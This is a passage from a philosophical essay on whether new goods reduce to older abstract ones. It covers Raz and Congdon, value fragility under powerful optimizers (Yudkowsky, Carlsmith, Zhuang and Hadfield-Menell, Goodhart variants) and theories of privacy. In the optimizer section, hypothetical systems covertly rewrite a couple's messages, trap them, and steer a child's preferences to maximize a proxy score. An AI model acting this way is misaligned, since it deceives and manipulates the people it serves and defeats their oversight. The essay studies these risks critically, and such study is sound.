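One is to say that w itself comes under a heading already on the list. The extra value of the songs is presumably aesthetic, and anyone who lists aesthetic experience can count it there. The same seems true of opera, so Raz's favourite example is less useful against short lists than it first appears. It is harder to find a heading for the value of teaching. When a pupil finally understands fractions after weeks of struggle, his teacher has something that combines knowledge, achievement and affection, but most of the knowledge and achievement belongs to the pupil. The rest seems to be more than pleasure, because a teacher who later found out that the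 boy had copied his answers would think she had lost more than a pleasant feeling.

The other defence is to add rules of combination to the list of abstract goods, which the list needs if some wholes are organic. These rules must not mention the new good, since a rule such as "combine words and music in the way that operas do" merely adds opera to the list under another name. They must also be definite enough to help us decide whether a given combination is good. "Combine goods well" mentions no particular practice, but it is too vague for this.

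Some rules meet both conditions. Moore thought that cruelty, which involves enjoying something bad such as another person's pain, is a great evil, even though pleasure usually isn't bad. The rule that enjoying someone's pain makes matters worse mentions no particular practice. It still applies correctly to people who laugh at a video of a stranger's humiliation, which Moore could hardly have imagined in 1903. Another such rule may be that affection is worth more when the other person returns it.

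Raz doubts that such rules can go very far. He compares a man who knows the bus timetable perfectly with a woman who is an excellent judge of wine. The man can tell others exactly how to reach his answers. The woman may be able to explain any one of her choices, but she can't write out a general procedure, because so many factors affect one another. Raz thinks that knowledge of specific values is like her knowledge of wine. The defender of a short list can reply that rules can exist without being written down. Children speak grammatically years before they can state a rule of grammar, and the new sentences they produce are still English. But the list with its unwritten rules would then be complete only as an inventory, and of little use to anyone who didn't already have the judgement.

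A harder problem for the reply is that the rules may change. Raz says the early Victorian novel developed into the mid-Victorian novel as the standards by which readers judged novels changed. If that is right, somebody who knew every general literary value in 1840, and every rule for combining them, might misjudge a novel of 1860. A defender of fixed rules would have to say there was a deeper rule all along, which favoured one kind of novel in 1840 and another in 1860. There may be such a rule, but nobody has stated it, and the claim that it must exist is hard to test.

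Raz describes two ways this kind of change happens gradually. People may come to like a variation on the usual standard until it becomes a standard in its own right. Or the old standard may leave something open, and one of several equally good interpretations may win general acceptance. In the second case the old good seems only to have become more definite, as the application reply would predict. But Raz thinks the line between the two processes is often too vague for anyone to say which has occurred. If he is right, the question of whether a good is new will sometimes have no answer.

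### Is this relativism?

Raz holds that a value needs a practice to come into existence but not to continue, so a thing can be good even in societies that do not prize it. Greek tragedy arose from particular practices of writing, staging and watching plays. Those practices died out long ago, but anyone can still appreciate the excellence of the plays. Once a value exists, Raz says, it "bears on everything, without restriction". Harcourt (2002), reviewing Raz's companion book *Value, Respect, and Attachment*, says Raz similarly aims there to approve of practices that appear to conflict while holding that values are universal.

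A practice also does not guarantee that what it sustains is good. Raz points out that the practices that create friendships also create forms of betrayal. A society may be wrong about what it prizes, and critics can use any facts and arguments they like to show it. He also distinguishes the fact that a good depends on a practice from the reason why it is good. Flowers make a suitable birthday present partly because other people think they do. But nobody thinks that other people's opinions are what make lilies beautiful, even if we would never have noticed their beauty without a certain upbringing.

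*On What Value, My Lord?* (Domazet 2009) sets out the criticisms Bernard Williams made when he commented on Raz's lectures. Williams said he didn't understand what it means for a value to exist. Raz had explained how a value begins but not what it is for a value to continue when nobody practises it any more. Williams also thought the view makes history puzzling. If liberal political values came into being in the eighteenth century and then applied to everyone, including people who had died long before, then medieval societies failed to recognize values that applied to them. Williams asked what was wrong with the pre-modern world that it missed them. He thought Raz could make his points about history without talking about the existence of values.

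According to Domazet, Raz replied that liberal values do not apply everywhere. They are political values that belong to certain kinds of political life, so debating liberalism with King Arthur makes no sense. Raz also warned against turning political values into universal moral ones. Domazet thinks Raz and Williams effectively agree on this point and have both accepted a form of relativism. That seems a fair description of what Raz says about politics, but it fits poorly with his earlier phrase "without restriction".

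This retreat doesn't weaken the claim that new goods are distinct. If a value applies only in certain kinds of society, it is harder to equate with a good that applies in all of them. The claim also doesn't depend on values existing in any special sense. We can ask whether what is good about opera differs from what is good about song without first deciding what it would mean for operatic excellence to exist, just as people compare two jokes without a theory of humour.

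Williams's question is awkward for the application reply too. If liberal values are applications of old goods, defenders of the reply have to explain why so many intelligent people failed to see what followed from those goods. They have an answer for goods that used to be impractical, but it is harder to see what conditions prevented a medieval king from tolerating heretics.

Korsgaard (2003), in *The Dependence of Value on Humanity*, another comment on the lectures, argues that humanity is the ultimate source of value. She draws on Kant's idea that the basic characteristic of humanity is the power to set ends, or adopt goals. Things with a common source can still be different goods, so her claim doesn't reduce the application reply's list to humanity alone. In Fletcher's terms, she explains why things are good rather than listing which things are.

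Raz agrees with some of this. The value of people is one of his four exceptions, so it doesn't depend on practices. But he holds that the point of being able to value things is that there are things to value, so people depend on goods like opera and friendship as much as those goods depend on people. In *The Practice of Value*, Raz (2007) responds to his commentators' criticisms by theme. Domazet reports that Raz kept the idea of judging things in two stages, where we have to know what kind of thing something is before we can say how good it is, and it makes no sense to ask how good a film is as architecture.

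### Congdon on concepts that change what they name

Raz says little about how people find words for a new good. Congdon, Moody-Adams's critic, starts with that question in *Moral Articulation* (2024). He uses "moral articulation" to mean forming new words and concepts that let people share experiences they have had trouble expressing. Several philosophers discuss the book in a Syndicate symposium, and Congdon replies to each.

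Congdon borrows from the philosopher Charles Taylor a contrast between describing something and articulating it. A sailor who calls the sea tempestuous doesn't affect the sea, but if he calls his own feelings tempestuous, he may begin to feel differently. Congdon thinks people who articulate something try to be faithful to it and change it at the same time. A man who realizes he has envied his brother for years may start to notice the envy, feel ashamed of it and let some of it go.

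Congdon uses this to argue against what he calls the immutability thesis, that if there are objective grounds for morality, they must be unchanging or rest on something unchanging. He criticizes Moody-Adams, who holds that people only deepen their grasp of concepts they already have. He calls views like hers "partial historicism" because they hold that moral beliefs and practices have a history but basic moral concepts don't, and he also finds this view in Kant and some utilitarians. The application reply similarly holds that beliefs and practices have a history but basic goods don't.

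In place of an unchanging core, Congdon proposes that what is good for people depends on the kind of creature they are, as Aristotle thought, and that people partly change what kind of creature they are by articulating it. He accepts that suffering, humiliation and domination were real and justified criticism before the new concepts arrived. But he thinks changes as deep as those in people's ideas of marriage, work and sex may create new ways of living well, which nobody can assess simply by comparing them with the old ones.

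Congdon's best-known examples, genocide and sexual harassment, are wrongs rather than goods. A boss's kisses were just as unwanted in 1950, before the term "sexual harassment" existed. Women who had the term could complain, organize and sue, but by doing so they mostly gained safety and respect at work, which are not obviously new goods. One could accept everything he says about these wrongs and still think the application reply is true of goods.

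Congdon's example comes from *Maurice*, E. M. Forster's novel about two young men in Edwardian England, where sex between men was a crime. Maurice and Clive have to work out what their love is, using metaphors, works of art and everyday talk. Congdon suggests that if many such couples formed social movements, they might reveal forms of happiness that others had overlooked and also create new ones. The example is well chosen, but it can also support the other side. Clive tells Maurice to read Plato's *Symposium*, so some of the help they get with their supposedly new form of love is over two thousand years old.

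Kristina Gehrman, in the Syndicate symposium, thinks Congdon should pay more attention to action. Once Maurice and Clive understand their relationship as a love affair, they can act under descriptions that were not available before, such as writing a love letter, being faithful or ending the affair. Marriage remains out of reach, because two people can't create it on their own. Gehrman calls the new options "specifications" of the good that people can achieve in action. This makes it easier to see what the two men have gained, but it also brings Congdon closer to the application reply, since a specification is a general good made particular.

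Congdon accepts her addition, except that he thinks people specify a good while acting on it rather than beforehand. Maurice may learn what it is to write a love letter by writing one. If so, nobody could have derived the specific good from the general one in advance. But that may show only that people learn by doing. Cooks often discover what a stew needs while making it, and that doesn't make the result a new kind of dish.

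Gehrman also doubts that new concepts reliably improve matters. Some critics think that marriage is an oppressive institution and that extending it to same-sex couples was a mistake. She says people could find out whether these critics were right only after the change, when it was too late to undo it. Congdon agrees that people who articulate something badly change the world for the worse, as well as making an intellectual mistake. So on his view, the fact that people have created something new is no evidence that it is good, as Raz also thought about practices.

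Mark Hopwood has a more fundamental objection. If people can change what it is to be human, they need a standard for judging whether a change is for the better, and human nature can't be that standard because it is what's changing. He imagines a future in which only some people learn to read minds and control other people's wills. "Be the kind of creature you are" would then be a political slogan and no longer a neutral starting point. Hopwood therefore recommends the Platonism of the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch, who believed in a Good that stands above all particular concepts and that nobody can define.

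Congdon replies that if Murdoch's Good never changes and tells us something definite about how to live, it is just the sort of unchanging core he wants to avoid. If it tells us nothing definite, then appealing to it is only a claim about the form of moral thinking. He says he is torn, but he is inclined to defend a minimal formal claim himself, that whatever is good is good for a kind of creature. This claim allows both the relevant kind and its needs to change.

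A list of goods containing only "the Good" would be complete but would give no guidance. If Hopwood is right, something permanent lies behind the changes, but his argument doesn't show that it resembles a list of six or seven goods.

Linh Mac, the third critic, asks whether articulation requires new concepts. Sometimes a person can't find the right word for an experience but believes, often correctly, that one exists. At other times no suitable word exists and somebody has to invent one. Mac thinks Congdon tends to conflate these cases. She also thinks he separates description from articulation too sharply. Carmita Wood, whose boss forced kisses on her, could already say that they were unwanted, and her ability to describe them helped her group find a name for the wider problem. The group considered "sexual intimidation" and "sexual coercion" before choosing "sexual harassment", which covered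 more of what had happened to its members. Mac's history suggests that people often approach a new concept through a series of old ones that nearly fit, as a defender of the application reply would expect.

Congdon answers that his book includes cases of both sorts, and that inventing a concept matters because it can change a whole society's way of life, whereas a person who learns an existing word changes only himself. He accepts that some expressions fall between description and articulation. But Mac observes that a woman who first applies the term to her own experience may be as deeply changed as the women who coined it. People can feel they have discovered something new when others have known it for a long time, so that feeling is poor evidence that a good is new.

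## The case that abstract goods give a powerful optimizer too much latitude

Raz's warning about general values applies to anyone who draws up a short list of them. One can define freedom in one line, as the value of being allowed to act as one sees fit. Raz thinks such lines are true as far as they go, and useful, because the people who hear them already know how to interpret them. They know, for example, that freedom doesn't cover driving on the wrong side of the road. But he thinks relying on the line alone, and denying that one has to understand a value in context, leads to "one of the most pernicious forms of fanaticism".

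The objection to short lists extends Raz's warning, which concerned people, to optimizers that may have only the wording of a list entry to guide them. On this objection, an abstract name such as "love" or "autonomy" lets a powerful optimizer produce something that fits the word but isn't what was meant by it.

This objection is compatible with the view that newly recognized goods are applications of abstract old ones. Suppose that privacy really is autonomy in a world of cameras and crowded cities, and that choosing one's spouse really is love and autonomy in a society where young people can support themselves. Then a list that includes love and autonomy omits neither good. But every good thing can fall under some name on the list without everything under those names being good. Similarly, all edible mushrooms are mushrooms, but a cook told to use whichever mushrooms are cheapest could pick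 poisonous ones.

Vague instructions usually do no harm. A woman who asks her husband to buy something nice for dinner gives him plenty of latitude, but he will look at perhaps a dozen things in a food shop, and he will be eating the dinner himself. A powerful optimizer searches far more options, including some that would never have occurred to the person who gave the instruction, and it may have no stake in the result except the score.

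### The claim that value is fragile

Yudkowsky makes the best-known version of the charge in *Value is Fragile* (2009). He argues that unless the goals that shape the future inherit human morals reliably and in detail, the future "will contain almost nothing of worth". He expects it to be dull, because most possible goals give nobody a reason to create anything that people could value. He would welcome a strange future, even a galaxy of beings whose pleasures he couldn't imagine.

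He supports this with three imagined minds, each of which has almost all human values but lacks one:

- A mind that never gets bored finds a single highly optimized experience and repeats it until the end of time.
- A mind that values feelings, but not what the feelings are about, feels that it has found the perfect lover and helped a friend, and has done neither.
- A mind that values everything except subjective experience makes real discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them. (Yudkowsky isn't sure that such a mind is possible.)

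He doesn't claim that every omission would be this bad, only that more than one would. His *In Praise of Boredom* names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the qualities he would put first on a list of those we must not lose.

Yudkowsky argues that even a very intelligent machine need not come to see repetition as worthless, because it may explore only to find the best option and then keep choosing it. Someone who has just moved to a town tries several restaurants to find the best one. If all she wants is the best dinner, she should then eat there every night. An optimizer with a fixed score explores for the same reason, and stops when further exploration would no longer improve its score. People also want novelty for its own sake, which Yudkowsky thinks is a quirk of human evolution that other minds need not share.

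Of the lists of goods by Rice, Fletcher, Hooker, Reichlin and Frankena, only Frankena's includes novelty. A defender of the shorter lists could adopt Hooker's assumption that goods have diminishing returns, which would make repetition less valuable even if variety is not listed. But an optimizer could not learn that assumption from the names on the list.

Yudkowsky's wiki article suggests that if an exact definition of worthwhile happiness took 1,000 bytes, a machine with 950 of them might produce none of the value, rather than 95% of it. He doesn't derive these figures. More usefully, he explains why a powerful optimizer might produce one good without another that usually accompanies it. Giving people a little more freedom tends to make them a little happier, so a weak optimizer told to maximize happiness might well give them freedom. A powerful one would look for anything that produces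 more happiness than freedom does, and would probably settle on a large number of brains set to maximum happiness. So the everyday link between freedom and happiness doesn't show that a machine could safely be given only one of them as a goal.

### Carlsmith's restatement and his doubts

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith restates the claim more carefully in *An even deeper atheism* (2024). He suggests that the broad lesson people take from Yudkowsky is that extreme optimization for a slightly wrong utility function (a rule that scores every possible outcome) tends to lead somewhere valueless or horrible. Carlsmith asks whether anyone has a formal argument for this. The closest he has seen concerns a variant of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target.

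The variant is called extremal Goodhart. A slightly wrong score may agree fairly well with the right one in familiar cases, but a powerful optimizer searches a much larger space of possibilities, where the agreement may break down. For example, the number of books in an ordinary house is a fair guide to how much its residents read, but the building with the most books in the city is probably a warehouse. If the agreement breaks down, an outcome with the highest possible wrong score gives us no evidence about its right score. We should then expect the outcome to be about as good as a random arrangement of matter, which isn't good at all.

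Carlsmith also quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral theories to train lines that share a stretch of track before they split. The theories all approve of giving to charity and condemn stealing from the poor, so in cases like these it hardly matters which one a person follows. Where the theories diverge, they lead to very different conclusions.

Carlsmith doesn't think the argument is airtight, because it needs an account of when and why the two scores stop agreeing, and he doesn't find one. He also cites the researcher Katja Grace, who pointed out that the losses in Yudkowsky's examples are very particular ways of being "slightly different". Removing consciousness from a description of the good life is a small edit that would change the life enormously, but most small edits might do much less damage.

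Carlsmith's most interesting doubt is that the argument may also rule out trusting humans, whose values differ slightly from one another too. Some of his friends are happy with the idea of repeating the best experience forever, or of spending their lives in a machine that gives them wonderful illusions. Classical utilitarians, who care about happiness and suffering, are like negative utilitarians, who care only about suffering, in most ways. But given unlimited power, the first group would aim at bliss and the second might prefer an empty universe. If any small difference is fatal, nobody can trust anybody else with great power, and people can't even trust themselves after a moving film has slightly changed their values. Carlsmith thinks that plenty of humans would do much better with such power than an AI that only makes paperclips.

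This doesn't refute the argument, since nobody has ever had that much power, and perhaps everyone should fear a human who got it. But it shows that "slightly wrong" is too crude a description. If some differences are harmless and others ruinous, we need to know which are which.

### Hollow readings of pleasure, relationships and autonomy

Yudkowsky's example of a mind without boredom leads directly to a hollow reading of pleasure. The optimizer works out the most pleasant minute a brain can have and plays it over and over in as many brains as it can maintain. This life has no variety, and nobody in it has anything to be pleased about, since they haven't done or encountered anything. A strict hedonist might reply that nothing is missing, so whether a reading is hollow depends partly on which theory of well-being is true.

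Requiring that both partners in a relationship be real isn't enough. Suppose a system keeps a married couple together by rewriting their messages to each other, so that each is devoted to someone kinder and funnier than their actual spouse, and by secretly making it impractical to move out. They spend every evening together and say they are very satisfied. But they don't truly know each other, and they aren't free to leave, so staying isn't a choice.

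On Hooker's account, autonomy involves having important options and considered values. An optimizer could satisfy this account by raising a girl to think only one career worthwhile and then offering her forty. At eighteen she reviews her values, agrees with them, and chooses freely, but she lacks judgements that she reached without being steered towards them. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill 2025), an essay on how hard it would be to reach a nearly ideal future, raises a similar worry about whole societies. People might engineer their own and their children's preferences so that everyone is content with a future far worse than it could have been.

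In each case one can add the missing condition to the definition. A system that understands ordinary English might not need that addition, and some researchers propose giving machines much richer descriptions of value than a single word. But how much is lost if a definition names some of the conditions and leaves others out?

### Twelve units and four features

Suppose a system has twelve units of effort to divide among four features of a couple's relationship: the time they spend together, the satisfaction they report, their freedom to leave, and their true knowledge of each other. If the true value of the relationship is the product of the units given to each feature, the best division is three units each, which is worth 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81.

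Suppose someone tells an optimizer to maximize only time × satisfaction. The even division scores 3 × 3 = 9. Units given to freedom or knowledge add nothing to the score, so the optimizer moves them all to time and satisfaction, giving each 6 units and scoring 36. The true value of this division is 6 × 6 × 0 × 0 = 0.

The designer notices that freedom to leave is missing and adds it to the objective. The optimizer then gives 4 to each of the three features in the objective and nothing to knowledge, so the true value is still 0. An objective that includes three of the four features does no better than one that includes two, much as in Yudkowsky's story about the missing 50 bytes.

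This result depends entirely on the multiplication. Suppose instead that the true value is the sum of the square roots of the four numbers, so that each feature has diminishing returns but is worth something by itself, or that it is a plain sum.

| How the features combine | Best possible value | Objective names two features | Objective names three features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 81 | 0 | 0 |
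| Sum of square roots | 6.93 | 4.90 (71%) | 6.00 (87%) |
| Plain sum | 12 | 12 (100%) | 12 (100%) |

Optimizing an incomplete objective loses value with square roots, and each added feature recovers part of the loss. With a plain sum it loses nothing, but that also depends on every unit being worth the same wherever it goes. If a unit of mutual knowledge were worth three times as much as a unit of anything else, the best division would be worth 36, and an optimizer that ignored knowledge would achieve only 12.

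The example also shows why the charge is about *powerful* optimizers. Suppose a couple know each other well and could part at any time, but they rarely meet and don't enjoy it much when they do. They start with 1 unit each of time and satisfaction and 5 each of freedom and knowledge. The optimizer is still told to maximize time × satisfaction and moves two units at each step, while the true value is again the product of all four goods.

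| Time, satisfaction, freedom, knowledge | Score on the objective | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 5, 5 | 1 | 25 |
| 2, 2, 4, 4 | 4 | 64 |
| 3, 3, 3, 3 | 9 | 81 |
| 4, 4, 2, 2 | 16 | 64 |
| 5, 5, 1, 1 | 25 | 25 |
| 6, 6, 0, 0 | 36 | 0 |

A marriage counsellor with the same incomplete objective who could move only four units would only have helped this couple. The score rises at every step, so it doesn't show when the true value begins to fall.

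An objective can also go wrong without omitting anything. If the designer names all four features and adds them up, every division scores 12, so the objective doesn't favor the even one. If the designer squares the numbers before adding them, the optimizer puts all twelve units into a single feature and destroys the relationship. A designer who multiplies the features but counts time and satisfaction twice gets 4, 4, 2 and 2, which keeps 64 of the 81. An objective that treats each feature as indispensable but weights them wrongly therefore does much better than one that names them all but combines them wrongly. Even if the application reply is true, it supplies only the names of the features, not the way to combine them.

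### The theorem on omitted attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell had already proved something similar in general terms in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021). They describe a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose objective refers to only some of them. Their three main assumptions are that the person always prefers more of any attribute, that increasing one attribute leaves fewer resources for the others, and that each attribute has a lowest possible level.

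Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem is that if the robot's optimization settles, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest level. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase a listed attribute, and get a higher score, so its optimization wouldn't have settled. They point out that this outcome isn't necessarily bad, and it isn't bad for the plain sum in the example above.

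The second theorem is much stronger. Optimizing any incomplete objective eventually pushes the person's well-being below any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough and a further condition holds. Roughly, the condition is that no attribute can go to infinity, in either direction, while the overall result stays above a given level. A plain sum with a plain budget fails this condition, because if the features could go below zero, the system could set time at 1,012 and mutual knowledge at −1,000, and the total would still be 12.

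They illustrate the model with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the true value is the sum of the four. Attention is limited, so the squares of the four numbers can't add up to more than 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder and more costly, and well-being is extremely hard. When the designers optimize revenue and engagement quality, true value rises at first, then levels off and falls. The same happens whichever two attributes they choose.

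The size of the loss depends on how low the omitted attributes can go. If none can fall below zero, the website's best possible result is 5 on each attribute, for a total of 20. Optimizing only two of them gives about 7.1 on each, for a total of about 14.1, or 71% of the best. That is a serious loss but not a catastrophe. The catastrophe in the second theorem comes from attributes that can become very bad, such as freedom from pain. This is a reason to worry about lists of *goods* in particular, because a designer who lists only things worth having may forget to mention severe pain.

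The scarcity assumption also matters. An optimizer may gain nothing by removing a couple's freedom to leave, unless people who are free to leave spend less time together. Some goods also support each other, as when people enjoy an evening more because they know each other well. But, as in Yudkowsky's argument about freedom and happiness, this support protects the omitted good only until the optimizer finds a way to get the same result with fewer resources.

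*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) reports that Neth, reviewing Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem in 2026, argued that it covers too few kinds of objective. The theorem considers only objectives that leave attributes out. Neth thinks an objective could also be sensitive to every attribute but simpler than what people value. If the application reply is true, a short list of abstract goods is closer to Neth's kind of objective, because everything good falls under one of its headings.

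Cross and colleagues find that such objectives can be catastrophic too, under certain conditions. Their simplest model has a limited number of states of the world, and tests ensure that a machine's values match human values in all but a small fraction of them. If people don't regard any state as perfect, a single wrongly valued state is enough for catastrophe. In their example, a machine controls two railway switches. Its values match its designers' for three of the four settings, but it gives the highest value to the fourth, which makes two trains collide. With ten switches there would be 1,024 settings to check. If people regard many states as perfect, the tests can be less strict, because the machine has to be wrong about more states before it can be sure to do harm.

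These results show what could slip through a test, but not how often it would. A machine that agreed with people about every other setting would be unlikely to favor collisions by accident. The results also describe what happens as the machine's power to optimize grows without limit, so Cross and colleagues conclude that designers should restrict that power. They mention one proposal, the quantilizer, which picks from, say, the best tenth of its options instead of taking the very best, and so would usually miss the freakish option at the top.

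Others have tried to say when optimizing an imperfect measure does harm. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) distinguishes cases where the real goal reaches its maximum along with the measure, stalls below its maximum, or falls to its minimum. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that further optimization is useless if very large gaps between the measure and the goal are common enough, and makes things worse if they are more common still. This supplies part of the account that Carlsmith found missing, but we would still need to know how common large gaps are between, say, love and a given definition of love.

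Adding more goods to a list can also be dangerous. In the central example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), a system that gets even a small reward for reaching something that is only a means can do best by staying there forever and never going on to the goal. So designers can't make a list safe just by including everything people care about, because they also have to know which of those things are good only as means.

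Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose letting the person change the objective from time to time, as she sees which attributes are running short. People did something similar with marriage and privacy when they noticed that something was being lost in arrangements that were perfectly good by the usual descriptions, and gave it a name. The remedy works only if somebody can see the loss and can still change the instructions, but the couple with the rewritten messages would not have complained.

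### Do goods multiply?

The charge is therefore strongest if goods combine by something like multiplication, and Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that the value of the future may well work this way. They suggest that a future of happy, free clones could fall far short of the ideal because it lacks diversity, and that a diverse future of happy engineered drones could fall far short too. In their toy model, each of several factors gets a random score between 0 and 1, and the value of the future is the product of the scores. With five factors, a future with four perfect scores and one score of 0.1 is worth only 0.1. The average score is 0.5, but the average value is about 0.03. Three-quarters of futures are worth less than 0.034, while the best one in a thousand are worth about 0.48 or more.

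The model assumes that the factors are independent and that nobody tries to improve the outcome. In reality, societies that do well on freedom often do well on health too, and people try to correct what is going badly. Moorhouse and MacAskill restrict their claim to futures without a serious, coordinated effort to bring about the best outcome. An optimizer with a bad objective would do worse than the model predicts, because it would actively reduce the factors it ignored.

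They also describe someone who has good friends, enough money and work she likes, but suffers from chronic pain or severe depression. They think her well-being might be closer to that of an average life than to that of the best lives. This seems right, but it doesn't show that goods combine by multiplication. If they did, a person whose health was close to zero would get almost nothing from her friends. But many seriously ill people would say that their friends are what makes life worth living.

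Moorhouse and MacAskill find that views on which value simply adds up aren't safe either. They think the best uses of resources may be many times better than ordinary good ones, so a future that spread its resources over pleasant but mediocre things would lose most of the possible value. This is a larger version of the case of the unit worth three times as much. If bad things count separately from good ones, even a tiny proportion of them can spoil an otherwise excellent future.

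The goods on the usual lists probably don't all combine in the same way. Consciousness is the best candidate for a factor that multiplies everything, since it's hard to see what would be good about friendship or pleasure if nobody experienced them. Contact with reality seems to multiply knowledge and friendship but not pleasure, because a man can enjoy a film whose events aren't real. Whole goods, such as friendship and achievement, look more like a sum of square roots, which matches Hooker's assumption of diminishing returns, since a person with no achievements can still have a good life with her friends. If value is such a sum, an optimizer that left out one of six equally important goods would still achieve about 91% of the best possible value.

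The features within a single good are more likely than separate goods to multiply, so that losing one feature can remove most of the value. This is especially true of what Raz calls mixed goods, though even their features don't multiply perfectly. Two people who spend a week on holiday together under false names may have a nice time, but forty years of marriage under false names would lose most of what was good about it, however many evenings they spent together. So a designer who forgot to list aesthetic experience might do moderate damage, while one who listed love but defined it by time together and reported satisfaction could lose nearly all of love's value.

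## Is everything good about privacy explained by older goods?

Powerful optimizers are dangerous whether or not new goods are old ones in new conditions, so the danger can't settle that question. Privacy is the best test, because lawyers and philosophers have tried since 1890 to explain it by something older. They have proposed property, love, trust, freedom and dignity. If any of these explains everything good about privacy, short lists of goods can safely leave privacy out.

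Most of this literature is about rights, and what is true of rights may not be true of goods. A right is a claim that other people must respect, whereas a good makes a life better. Taking a violinist's violin violates her property right, but her main loss is music. So privacy could come under an old right and still be a new good. It could also have a right of its own without being a new good, like the free press in Griffin's account. The cases in this literature are still relevant to goods, and so are the reasons writers give for minding what happens in them, because those reasons are claims about what people lose.

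### Thomson and Scanlon on what the right protects

In *The right to privacy* (1975), the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson remarks that nobody seems to have a very clear idea what this right is. People often call it the right "to be let alone". But if the police watch Smith through the walls of his house with an X-ray device and listen to him with an amplifier, they have let him alone, since they never touched him or went near him, and yet they have surely invaded his privacy. And somebody who hits Jones on the head with a brick hasn't let him alone, but this has nothing to do with privacy.

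Thomson concludes that the right to privacy is a cluster of other rights, mainly rights over one's property and one's own person. In one of her examples, quoted in Jeffrey Reiman's *Privacy, intimacy, and personhood* (1976), somebody looks at a pornographic picture that you keep in a wall-safe. According to Thomson, he violates your right that your belongings not be looked at, which is part of owning them. She thinks people have similar rights over their bodies, including rights not to be looked at or listened to, and that the police violate these in Smith's case. People waive the right not to be looked at when they walk down the street, but not when they stay at home.

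According to course notes from Pomona College, Thomson holds that you have the right to privacy because you have certain other rights, and not the other way round. If she is right, the word "privacy" is a convenient label that explains nothing, as the application reply implies.

Thomson accepts that this leaves some things out. She thinks there is no right that private individuals not gossip about you, however much it hurts, and that the freedom of the press outweighs any right not to be distressed by what newspapers publish. This is consistent as a theory of rights, which doesn't have to explain rights that don't exist. It is less helpful about goods, because a man whose neighbours all know about his bankruptcy has lost something, whether or not anybody violated his rights.

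Thomas Scanlon replied in the same year. The current *Privacy* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as denying that he has any general right not to be looked at. He has an interest in not being looked at when he doesn't want to be, but he thinks a right as broad as that interest would be unworkable. He thinks the various rights of privacy share a foundation in our "special interests" in being free from certain kinds of intrusion. Each society protects these interests by marking out zones, such as the home, where people needn't always be alert for observers. Scanlon thinks the zones could be drawn in many ways, as long as people generally understand and respect them.

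The Pomona College notes describe two good cases that Scanlon raises against Thomson. In the first, a friend has lent you a picture, which you keep in a hotel safe. Someone who looks at it with an X-ray device invades your privacy, though you own neither the picture nor the safe. Thomson could say that whoever lends a picture also lends some of the owner's rights over it. In the second, someone peers through your bathroom window hoping to see you come out of the shower, but you aren't there. Thomson could say that he violated your right that your belongings not be looked at, but that would make his offence seeing your towels rather than trying to see you.

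Zones don't fully explain privacy either. In Pomona College's *Philosophy of Law Spring 2018* notes, a student points out that a snooper who sees something private wrongs you more than one who sees nothing, though both have entered the same zone.

Scanlon's argument is a stronger objection to Thomson than to the view that newly recognized goods are applications of old ones. The special interest he describes is largely an interest in not having to be on one's guard. That is worth having, but it sounds like a mixture of ease and freedom, and several lists of goods already include pleasure and autonomy.

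### Privacy for the sake of relationships

James Rachels, who responded to both of them in *Why privacy is important* (1975), says privacy matters for more than one reason. Sometimes the reason is obvious, as when a chess player analysing an adjourned game doesn't want his opponent to overhear. But people also care about privacy when they have nothing to win or hide. Rachels explains this by saying that we behave differently with different people, and that these differences help make the relationships what they are. A headteacher may joke with her brother in a way she never would with her pupils' parents. If the parents could always listen in, she would have to choose one manner for everybody. So we need to control who has access to us, and to information about us, to keep the variety of relationships we want.

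Rachels presents this as a defence of privacy against Thomson, and he thinks the right to privacy is distinctive. But his explanation of why privacy is valuable supports a short list of goods. If privacy matters because it lets people have many kinds of relationships, then it is a means to relationships, which are already on nearly every list.

Privacy may not even be necessary for treating different people differently. The Pomona notes on Scanlon point out that people like Warren and Brandeis, the Boston lawyers who first argued for a right to privacy, had servants and so were always observed. They still treated their wives, clients and friends differently. It was enough that the servants pretended not to hear and didn't repeat what they heard.

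Charles Fried connects privacy more closely to older goods. According to the older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Privacy* entry, he holds that love, friendship and trust are possible only if people have privacy and grant it to one another. The case is most convincing for trust. Parents who track their son's phone all day may know that he is at the library, but they aren't trusting him to be there. To trust him, they have to leave something unchecked. On this view privacy is part of trust, so someone who listed loving relationships among the goods and understood them properly would already have included it.

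That may be why Fried can also say that privacy has intrinsic value. A part of something good in itself can also be good in itself without needing its own place on the list, as the slow movement is part of what makes a symphony good.

Reiman thinks Scanlon and Rachels are right to reject Thomson's view, but for the wrong reasons. According to Henderson's summary in *A Privacy Reading List*, he objects that views like Rachels's treat intimacy as a commodity, as if it depended on keeping information scarce. This criticism is fair, since a patient may tell her therapist things she has never told her husband without being closer to the therapist. Reiman himself thinks that when others respect a person's privacy, they give her a kind of moral licence, recognizing her as in charge of her own life. This explains cases that appeals to relationships can't, such as a widower with no friends who still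 draws the curtains.

But Reiman has only replaced one old good with another, since being in charge of one's own life is roughly what most people mean by autonomy. *The right to privacy unveiled* reports that even among philosophers who reject Thomson's reduction, one group, perhaps the majority, treats the right to privacy as a right of control and "a form of autonomy". These philosophers disagree with Thomson about rights but agree with the application reply about goods.

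### A watcher whom nobody detects

To test whether privacy has a remainder, meaning something good about it that the listed goods don't explain, we can remove everything they do explain and see what is left. Suppose a man owns the X-ray device and amplifier from Thomson's example. For ten years he watches the woman across the street whenever she is at home. He never interferes with her, makes no recordings and tells nobody. Neither she nor anyone else ever suspects him. When he dies, his landlord throws the device away. Has she lost anything?

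She has lost no pleasure. Her experiences were exactly what they would have been without him, so a hedonist has to say that her life went no worse. It is natural to protest that she would have been horrified to find out. But she didn't find out, and the horror itself needs explaining. People are upset to learn that someone has been watching them because they think it is bad to be watched. (Thomas Nagel made the same point about betrayal, which makes us unhappy when we discover it because it was bad already.)

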